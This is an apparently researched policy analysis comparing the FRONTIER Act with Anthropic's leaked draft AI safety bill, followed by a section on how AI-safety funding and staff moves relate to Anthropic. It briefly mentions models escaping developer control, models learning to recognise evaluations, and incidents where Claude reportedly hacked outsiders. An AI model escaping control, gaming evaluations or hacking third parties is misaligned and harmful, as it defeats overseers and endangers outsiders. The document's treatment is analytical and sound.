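No federal law gives an American agency the kind of power over frontier models that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has over reactors. Two proposals in 2026 would have given the Commerce Department part of that power. One was the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. The other was a draft bill that Anthropic privately circulated to congressional offices and Politico published on 16 October.

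The two texts have a lot in common, including the numbers they use to define a catastrophe. But *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls Anthropic's draft much weaker than the other and argues that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Commerce licenses them and can revoke the licence | They register with Commerce and certify themselves |
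| Payment | The developer hires the evaluator | The developer may pay, but not according to the result |
| Standards | Commerce writes and updates them | Commerce has no power to set them |
| Harm that justifies blocking a model | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same figures |
| Who blocks a model | Commerce, by an order that takes effect at once | A federal court, if Commerce persuades it |
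| Security | Developers describe their protections in a framework, under minimum rules from Commerce | Provisions that Hashim considers better |
| Automated AI research | No section of its own, but the bill covers internal use of models | Specific provisions |
| State laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports | Overrides them | Overrides them, and stops states from suspending models over catastrophic risk |

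### Evaluators that the labs choose

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts its strictest duties on developers that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Each must hire an "independent verification organization", a private evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. To get the licence, the evaluator must show that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. At least every six months, it sends a report to the government and the developer at the same time.

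Anthropic's draft has no licensing for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal think tank, expects that they would therefore compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Suppose one evaluator charges $2 million and asks for every training record, while another charges $500,000 and asks for a summary. A lab that only wants to satisfy the law will hire the second. The first then loses clients until it asks for less. The draft's rule against paying for a particular result doesn't prevent this, because the lab chooses the evaluator before there is any result.

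Jack Clark of Anthropic and Gillian Hadfield proposed private regulators in 2023, relying on government oversight to limit this danger. Anthropic's draft kept the private evaluators but left out most of the oversight.

FRONTIER reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the developer still picks the evaluator. The main deterrent is that Commerce must revoke an evaluator's licence if models the evaluator verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the evaluator had identified the flaw and the developer failed to fix it. But the bill protects licensed evaluators from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

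FRONTIER's safety standard is also looser than its reputation suggests. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $200 billion in expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster could pass, because the expected loss would be $100 billion. Simeon Campos had asked for a maximum probability of catastrophe in 2023, but the bill doesn't set one.

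A developer that refuses to hire an evaluator, give it access or answer its report can be fined up to $1 million a day. The bill has no separate fine for ignoring the evaluator's recommendations, although the Commerce Department could issue regulations requiring corrective action.

The bill improves on SB 53 in one respect, because it would require developers to report a loss of control of a frontier model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. This requirement would probably have covered the 2026 Hugging Face hack.

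### Who can stop a model

Under both texts, a model can be blocked only if it poses a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft counts only risks from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. FRONTIER also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

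FRONTIER counts only harm from a single incident. A model that helped with 500 separate attacks, each causing $10 million of damage, would do $5 billion of harm without meeting the threshold. But the test concerns what could happen. No one has reported damage anywhere near $1 billion from the Hugging Face hack, but Commerce could argue that it revealed a risk of something much worse.

Under FRONTIER, the Secretary of Commerce can order a developer to stop developing, selling or internally using a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step in an emergency. Anyone who defies the order faces a fine of up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if the violation is wilful.

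Anthropic's draft reverses the sequence by requiring Commerce to petition a federal court and prove the danger before a model could be blocked. The court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the independent evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Suppose an order would cost the developer and its customers $3 billion, and the model has a 5% chance of enabling an attack that costs $100 billion. The expected loss from the attack is $5 billion, so a judge who weighed both would block the model. But the draft lists only the cost of the order as something to consider. A judge would still hear about the danger, because Commerce has to prove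 it, and might weigh it anyway, but only the developer's lawyers could point to an explicit instruction in the statute.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, adds that the government would probably learn what happens inside a lab only through an evaluator the lab had chosen. Commerce might then have to prove its case using only the evidence a lenient evaluator had collected. He thinks the government must be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards.

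### The fear of a government that abuses the power

Anthropic had reason to worry about how an administration might use such a power. Hashim describes the company as a target of a "capricious" executive branch. Mowshowitz says the government has already, in practice, forced Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market, and that the improvised way it did so damaged relations with American allies. He would prefer a formal procedure that a company could quickly challenge in court.

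FRONTIER provides such a procedure, but it is not especially quick. A developer has ten days to ask Commerce for a hearing, and Commerce has another 30 to decide. Except on constitutional claims, no court can review the first order until Commerce issues a final one. The first order can last up to 45 days, so a developer could lose more than six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence. That is about as long as the training delay Amodei called very substantial in November. A final order lasts 90 days and Commerce can renew it, although a court can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

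The bill has some protection against abuse. Commerce must publish its final orders, with redactions, and explain them to Congress. Neither other agencies nor the President could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk by any other route. Anthropic's draft has a similar limit, according to Stanciuc.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the use of courts by comparing the draft to American rules on urgent workplace and chemical dangers. He said the standard of proof should guard against abuse but not be so high that the government never uses the power. Mowshowitz replied that mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible, and pointed out that under the workplace safety law, the government can get a temporary court order without first notifying the company.

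In the December post on X that 凤凰网 translated, Dario Amodei argued more broadly that agencies with unlimited power to block a product may never have to develop a rigorous process, and so may approve too much. He thinks agencies that must justify themselves to a court are often stricter in practice.

That could well be true of a regulator that approves every product before sale, but under Anthropic's draft a lab needs no approval, so a model stays available whenever Commerce is unprepared or loses in court. FRONTIER would also make Commerce put its reasons in writing and defend them at a hearing and later in court. The two texts differ mainly in what happens during the dispute. If an order under FRONTIER is mistaken, the developer would lose weeks of sales or research, whereas under the draft the public would be exposed to a model that might be dangerous for as long as the court takes to rule.

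### Rules that cannot change, and the states

Both bills would bar states from requiring more of developers than federal law does on incident reporting, outside evaluation and disclosure about catastrophic risk. Federal preemption can instead set a minimum that states may exceed. Hashim expects both bills to override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Both leave child protection to the states.

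A ceiling does less harm if regulators can strengthen the federal rule later. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, argued that a law preempting many state safety laws should at least create a federal regime that can evolve. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. If an evaluation method became useless, for example because models had learned to recognise it, neither the states nor Commerce could require a better one, so Congress would have to pass another law.

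FRONTIER gives Commerce 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and requires a review every year. Commerce can raise the computing power, revenue and spending thresholds that determine which companies the bill covers, but it cannot lower them. If a cheaper training method let a much smaller company build an equally dangerous model, Commerce could not extend the law to that company.

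FRONTIER's preemption also has no expiry date. State attorneys general could receive developers' reports and sue over violations, but states would have no say over the content of the rules. A stricter state proposal, such as the one in Massachusetts for outside evaluations every four months instead of FRONTIER's six, would conflict with the federal ceiling.

Anthropic's draft was better on some subjects. Hashim credits it with good provisions on company security and with ways to handle both models that escape containment and the risks of automated AI research. FRONTIER deals with these mostly through general duties. Large developers must give Commerce a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months, and an emergency order can stop that use. But no section specifically addresses AI systems that speed up the development of their successors,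 which METR was investigating at Anthropic that autumn.

### What criticism changed at Anthropic

When Politico published the draft, an Anthropic spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Within days Cimino said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. He wanted the new wording to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. He also said the harm thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

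Amodei conceded more in December. He wrote that several congressional offices had asked to see Anthropic's policy framework, published in mid-2026, in legislative form. He said the draft was meant to be one part of a long process, and that he had not read it because the company was not seriously trying to pass it. He accepted responsibility for two mistakes: the text should not have looked like a complete bill, and its preemption was too broad.

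He also promised that Anthropic would support five measures in state and federal law:

- internal risk assessments;
- mandatory testing and audits;
- embedded evaluators with access similar to that of employees;
- waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build better AI;
- slowing or blocking the release of models for safety reasons.

He said preemption should serve mainly as a floor, which is now a more demanding position than FRONTIER's, since the bill sets a ceiling. FRONTIER requires risk assessments and outside evaluation, and it lets Commerce block models. It gives evaluators access on request but does not station them inside labs, and it has no waiting period. Anthropic would therefore have to seek amendments to FRONTIER, or support another bill, to get everything on its list.

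The company clearly changed its position on preemption because of criticism, since Cimino announced the revision in response to it. The other changes are harder to attribute. Amodei had already proposed embedded evaluators and a slower pace of development in September, before the leak, and Cimino said some of those ideas were too new for the draft. Amodei has not given up the argument for courts.

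Anthropic has also not promised new legislative text. Amodei is unsure that drafting it is the right way to work with Congress, and may offer members an informal framework instead. He accepts that people may disagree about how to implement each measure and what can pass. Critics can check his promise against the bills Anthropic supports and the amendments it requests, but only if those requests become public. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that Amodei's proposals had met a chilly reception outside the company.

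### The other companies and their political money

OpenAI made its proposal to Congress publicly, publishing a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders. Khan (2026) examines the blueprint in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Critics could read it before lawmakers used it, whereas they saw Anthropic's confidential draft only because someone leaked it.

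At the state level, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and OpenAI and Google now disagree with Anthropic over the Massachusetts bill. But OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53. All three companies signed the White House accord in September.

Anthropic also signed the accord, but its leaked draft was stricter. It would have required evaluators to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours and allowed a court to block the model. The draft was still weaker than the main bill in Congress. Whether it accommodated the industry depends partly on whether that bill or the companies' accord would have prevailed without it.

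Some companies objected to outside evaluation even in the Great American AI Act, the June discussion draft that preceded FRONTIER. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements. A law with strong evaluations will probably have to pass despite this kind of opposition or win companies over by offering preemption, which gives them one set of rules instead of many. Cimino said some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not also restrict regulation.

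Leading the Future, the industry's political fund, makes strict bills riskier to sponsor, because a member of Congress who supports one can expect attack ads like those the fund ran against a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Amodei says Anthropic has paid for efforts to counter the fund. Those efforts may protect lawmakers who want strong rules, but some of these lawmakers may then owe part of their political support to a company they would be regulating, and could find it harder to reject that company's drafts.

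### The influence of researchers

The leaked draft came from a company, not independent researchers, so it provides little direct evidence of whether governance researchers accommodate labs. FRONTIER is a better test because researchers helped shape it. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an author from Fathom, which promotes independent verification, writes that he and his colleagues devised the model of licensed evaluators on which the June draft builds. This is Fathom's own claim to credit, but the bill does use its term, "independent verification organization".

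Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would have restricted, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. The July bill moves in the direction Bullock wanted by limiting preemption to three named subjects, but it also makes the preemption permanent.

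The July bill also weakened the proposal by dropping the June draft's protections for employees who report dangers, although it lets anyone report an incident to Commerce confidentially. The lack of protections matters more now that OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers.

In a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, one of the bill's sponsors, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving it. Fathom likewise thanked Obernolte and Trahan for taking suggestions from across the field. Sponsors often describe their bills as the product of wide consultation, and neither statement identifies who asked for which change. Still, the two successive texts and the published criticism of the first are better evidence that research influenced a bill than most of the record offers.

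It also counts against the claim that researchers ask only for what labs will accept. They helped design a system in which an official can stop a company from using its own model, and Bullock publicly attacked a lab's weaker alternative. Supporters of FRONTIER, such as King of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, praise it for licensing evaluators instead of writing technical standards into law. But researchers who support it are also supporting letting labs choose their evaluators and limiting how strict state laws can be. Whether those concessions are worthwhile depends on how Commerce would use its powers and how much stronger state laws would otherwise have become.

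### Where the bills stand

FRONTIER went to two House committees on 23 July and had six sponsors, three from each party (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven other AI measures, or versions of them, made more progress that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. FRONTIER will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. If it expires, its sponsors could reintroduce it. Anthropic's text remains a discussion draft, and its author has disowned part of it.

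The Senate may produce a different bill. Newsquawk, a financial news service, relayed a Punchbowl report that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had been close to proposing one, but that disagreements with Anthropic had put their agreement on hold. The report relied on unnamed sources, and it is unclear from the headline whether Anthropic wanted the bill to be stronger or weaker. According to the IAPP, House Democrats were preparing to create a select committee on AI if they won control in the November elections. The committee could subpoena companies for internal evidence that Commerce would otherwise have to get from evaluators the labs had hired.

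## Funding and the split between safety groups and Anthropic, 2025 to 2026

The leaked draft bill angered longtime allies of Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers and policy experts who worry about AI risk were among the company's closest supporters for most of its five-year history. In autumn 2026, some of the best known of them publicly broke with it. Many safety groups stood to receive large donations from Anthropic shareholders, so the break is some evidence on whether money keeps critics of the labs quiet.

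### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving, by far the largest donor to AI safety, began with the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff of its own and works closely with Coefficient, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the couple moved their Anthropic stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Outsiders cannot tell whether that nonprofit is Good Ventures or whether the proceeds will pay for AI safety work. The transfer removes the couple's personal financial interest in the stake, but the charity that holds the shares can give away more if the price rises.

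Anthropic's founders and staff may soon become larger donors than Moskovitz and Tuna. The company listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*). Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. By comparison, Coefficient has directed about $8 billion since 2014. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at that price, into a public benefit fund, and it matches its employees' gifts of shares with its own stock.

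These sums rise and fall with the share price. In March 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the founders' pledge at about $37.8 billion. The pledge's value had roughly tripled by the listing. Anthropic's market value closed at about $1.76 trillion on the first day, then fell closer to $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, the pledge would be worth about $75 billion.

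Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Her example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in, along with METR, to investigate the Hugging Face hack. Coefficient had given Redwood $36 million in November 2025. But most of the money Coefficient has given away so far came from Facebook shares, so Stan's description fits expected donations better than those already made.

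Nobody knows how much of the new wealth will reach AI safety. In a widely cited estimate, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe put the amount that the leading American AI firms could add to philanthropy at $37 billion a year or more. Much of that may go to causes such as malaria prevention and animal welfare. Even 2% of $37 billion would give AI safety $740 million a year, nearly twice what Coefficient spent on the field in 2025.

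A single nonprofit has little reason to protect Anthropic's share price. Suppose a group receives $10 million a year from donors whose wealth is all in Anthropic shares, and it publishes a critical report that lowers the share price by 5%. If the donors give in proportion to their wealth, the group loses $500,000. If the report offends them and they stop giving, it loses all $10 million. Depending on the goodwill of a few donors is therefore a more serious problem than depending on the market, and it would exist even if the share price never changed.

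Opponents of AI regulation use these funding links to argue that warnings about AI are a paid campaign. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) finds that industry insiders and political groups promote much of this argument, but concedes that many groups that warn about AI are well funded. Johnston is not neutral either, since he runs the Midas Project, which campaigns against AI companies' conduct. Donors have acknowledged most of the funding links. The links show who has an interest in the field, but they don't show whether its warnings are wrong.

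### Movement between funders, nonprofits and labs

People move between these organisations as well. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient in November 2025. He now works at Anthropic, where he led the scaling policy revision that dropped the promise to pause. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025. Jacob Trefethen left Coefficient to lead the OpenAI Foundation's work on using AI against disease. In the other direction, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR in August 2026, while METR staff were working inside Anthropic.

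Shared social circles matter too, as the theory of cultural capture predicts. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. In a forum post that Transformer quotes, Karnofsky wrote that many Anthropic employees were "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become a major source of donations for nonprofits that might review the company. Anthropic's policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but a reviewer that depends on donations from its employees might still qualify.

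Karnofsky also openly defended accommodation in the post, arguing for helping companies to do more "risk-reducing things that don't slow them down". He wrote as an employee of a lab, so his argument is weak evidence of what independent researchers think, but researchers who share his view may find it easier to raise money from his colleagues. Transformer expects Anthropic's staff to favour groups that run evaluations, study alignment or write pragmatic governance proposals. It expects little of their money to reach PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier development, or like-minded groups such as Evitable and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

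Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of not funding her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A rejected applicant is poorly placed to know a funder's reasons, and Coefficient may think that her methods don't work. Whatever Coefficient's reasons, if donors consistently prefer moderate groups, those groups can hire and publish more, and moderate proposals could come to dominate without anyone changing their mind.

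### A charity in the middle

Bak-Coleman objects to an arrangement in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities support organisations that call themselves independent evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell, the charity was called "Carboniferous Giving" and the evaluators were called "Cleaner Futures". He doubts that placing a charity between a company and its evaluator would remove the company's influence. He applies the test in METR's own conflict of interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have materially less trust in the assessment.

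Bak-Coleman expects the objection that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and some former employees have sold theirs. He answers that what matters is the structure, and whether the public can accept the evaluators' oversight as legitimate, rather than individual intentions.

He makes a strong case that the funding looks bad, but he does not identify an assessment that a donor softened. The oil comparison also leaves out a difference in motive. According to Transformer, Coefficient was funding AI safety work before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so it did not take up the subject to protect an investment in them. But a donor who sincerely believes that a careful company should lead the AI race has a reason both to invest in Anthropic and to fund groups that think well of it, which could bias the field in Anthropic's favor.

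The evaluators' main defence is their conflict of interest rules, which vary widely. METR takes no money from AI companies, their executives or "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". Read literally, this rule would allow a gift from an ordinary Anthropic engineer, but METR says it has generally been stricter and has turned donations down. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large labs. As of March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from lab employees.

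Another answer is to find more donors. Coefficient conceded in October 2025 that it held "a concentrated share" of the field's funding and asked others to join in and "correct our blind spots". But many of the most likely new donors got their money from AI companies. Suppose a group that relies on Coefficient for 80% of its budget cuts that share to 40% and raises 30% from Anthropic's staff and 30% from the OpenAI Foundation. No single donor could then close it down, but 60% of its income would come from people or institutions with a stake in the labs.

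Groups with these ties have criticised the labs anyway, which is the best answer to Bak-Coleman. Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, which published Hashim's attack on Anthropic's draft bill. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, also criticised the draft, although he had received donations from Anthropic's employees and support from Public First Action, a political group to which the company gave $20 million. Steven Adler co-founded Guidelight, Bak-Coleman's main example of the revolving door. He told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" and that many researchers he knew thought it the company most likely to get everyone killed.

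These cases are evidence against the idea that donors control what groups say, but weaker evidence of independence in Bak-Coleman's sense. Adler used to work at OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, and a reader could wonder whether ties to one lab make it easier to attack another.

### Calvin's nine complaints

In October 2026, after the draft bill leaked, Nathan Calvin of Encode asked what kind of company Anthropic really was and listed nine of its recent actions. Amodei replied at length. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list and summarises the answers.

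| What Calvin listed | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| A team to design its own chips; $500 billion of deals for computing power; Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks; heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research | Ordinary business, which predated his call to slow the frontier |
| The scaling policy without a promise to pause; a separate, weaker compliance framework with nothing binding on internal use of models | The company needed the flexibility |
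| A letter telling Congress that a misconfiguration explained incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, which the company later walked back; the remark "you can't do safety from second place"; the draft bill | Anthropic could have handled these better |

Amodei explained most of the list with what he calls the "race to the top". He argues that a company raises the standard for the whole industry by showing that it can build AI responsibly, and that it has far more influence if its models are among the best. He also listed steps that helped safety and cost Anthropic money, including its support for SB 53 and export controls, strict safeguards against biological misuse, the delay of a model called Mythos, a clash with the Pentagon and a refusal to sell to companies based in China.

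Mowshowitz agrees that these steps had serious downsides. He thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations, some of them invisible to the public, forced Anthropic to take them.

The theory explains the chips and the computing deals, since a company cannot stay at the frontier without them. But it would also justify almost any other investment in capability, and it includes no criterion for when staying ahead has become too dangerous. The record since 2023 is mixed. Other developers copied Anthropic's scaling policy, as the theory predicts, but competition was one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise to pause.

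Amodei thanked Calvin for the criticism and wrote that something would be wrong if companies as large as Anthropic "didn't get harshly criticized basically every day". Calvin's criticism included four items that many people would regard as normal for a technology company. The two disagree mainly about whether a company that warns of catastrophe should hold itself to ordinary business standards.

### Whether safety researchers should leave

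Jacob Coxon had gone further than Calvin in September. After moving from OpenAI to Anthropic, he left the industry, accusing both companies of "playing with our lives", according to AFP's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

In an open letter that Transformer published on 8 October, Yoshua Bengio (2026) told employees of frontier companies that if they truly prioritized safety, it was time to leave. He argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing a dangerous race enough, because it sometimes conflicted with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He admitted that he had once fallen into motivated reasoning himself, believing what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved.

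Bengio has a stake in this, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that builds AI meant to be safe by design, and the letter is partly an appeal for recruits. His position is still notable because he had helped write Europe's code of practice, and working with the companies on rules had not made him reluctant to criticise them. He now wrote that he did not expect sufficient government regulation in time.

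Carlsmith had made the opposite choice a year earlier. At Open Philanthropy he had written about how AI systems might seek power or scheme against their developers. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he announced that he would help design Claude's character and the "constitution" that describes it. This job supports the case for people like him to join a lab, because Anthropic will write the constitution whoever it employs, an outsider cannot write it, and someone who has spent years thinking about how models go wrong will probably do it better.

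Bengio concedes that there are "real reasons to continue", mainly that lab employees have far more information and resources than the public. If the most worried staff leave first, the labs keep the people least likely to alert outside evaluators.

The argument for leaving is that employees who stay make the company look safer than it is, and may come to accept what they would once have resisted. Coxon described an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which colleagues had accepted the race and concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible. Employees can also find it harder to speak freely. Carlsmith wrote only for himself, but he followed the ordinary courtesy of showing his post on safety staff at AI companies to the communications staff of both Anthropic and the funder Open Philanthropy before publishing it.

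*Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes the same dilemma. Many of Benton's former colleagues were terrified of the systems they were building. They felt that if they stopped, less conscientious people would replace them, and that if they continued, they might take part in enormous harm. Benton chose to join an evaluator. He thinks the political will to restrain AI is unlikely to appear while nobody outside the companies can see what happens inside them. Although his career is an example of the revolving door, he wants enforceable rules that require stricter incident reports, independent assessments and minimum standards for safety frameworks.

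### The statement of 18 November

The day before Anthropic's listing, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. They say the company has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation", and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company".

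*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the organisers' three charges against Anthropic: that it presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, that it "quietly" dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. The second charge is accurate, although "quietly" is unfair because the company announced and explained the change. The third is only partly right, since Anthropic asked for a weaker SB 1047 but then cautiously supported the amended bill.

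An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to get AI companies to compete on safety and that it remained true to its vision. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside Anthropic's headquarters and demanded a ban on self-improving AI.

According to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026), about 430 people had signed the statement by the evening of 19 November and more than 1,000 by 24 November. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, signed alongside the leaders of PauseAI. Dan Hendrycks, the head of the Center for AI Safety, said that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything". The coalition's breadth drew attention to the statement but makes the statement less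 useful as a guide to policy, because Verdon and PauseAI would presumably want opposite laws.

People who work on AI governance also signed, including the heads of MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* has three authors, all of whom signed. None of the roughly 90 people listed on the site at its launch gave METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research, GovAI or Encode as an affiliation, and Bengio was not among them.

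### What the missing names may mean

Hendrycks claims that some names are missing because groups that privately agreed with the criticism feared losing funding. He has not identified these groups, so nobody can ask them to confirm it.

The claim is plausible because one funder dominates the field and the next wave of donations may come from Anthropic's staff. But it comes from the statement's organiser, who would probably prefer to think that people stayed away out of fear rather than disagreement. There are other possible reasons for not signing. An evaluator that signs a verdict on Anthropic would struggle to present its next report on the company as impartial. METR and Calvin also didn't need the statement to make their views public, since METR had published its own findings on Anthropic less than two weeks earlier and Calvin had already made his criticisms under his own name.

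The leaders of PauseAI, Evitable and MIRI all signed, but Transformer had predicted in March that their groups would get little of the Anthropic money. They had less to lose than groups that could hope for it, so their signatures are weak evidence of how money affects groups that do expect it. Criticism by Hashim, Adler and METR is better evidence, since their organisations all have some link to the same network of donors, and it rules out complete capture.

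Partial capture would be harder to see. Groups would soften a sentence, decline to sign or choose a less awkward research question, and Hendrycks's claim, if true, describes this behaviour. Stronger evidence would be an email in which a director cites a donor as the reason for not signing, or a comparison showing that, among groups with similar views, those that relied on Coefficient or hoped for gifts from lab staff signed less often.

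Much of the new money also had not arrived when the dispute began. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so the groups that criticised the company in 2026 mostly lost possible future donations rather than funding they already depended on. That will change once groups start using these donations to pay salaries.
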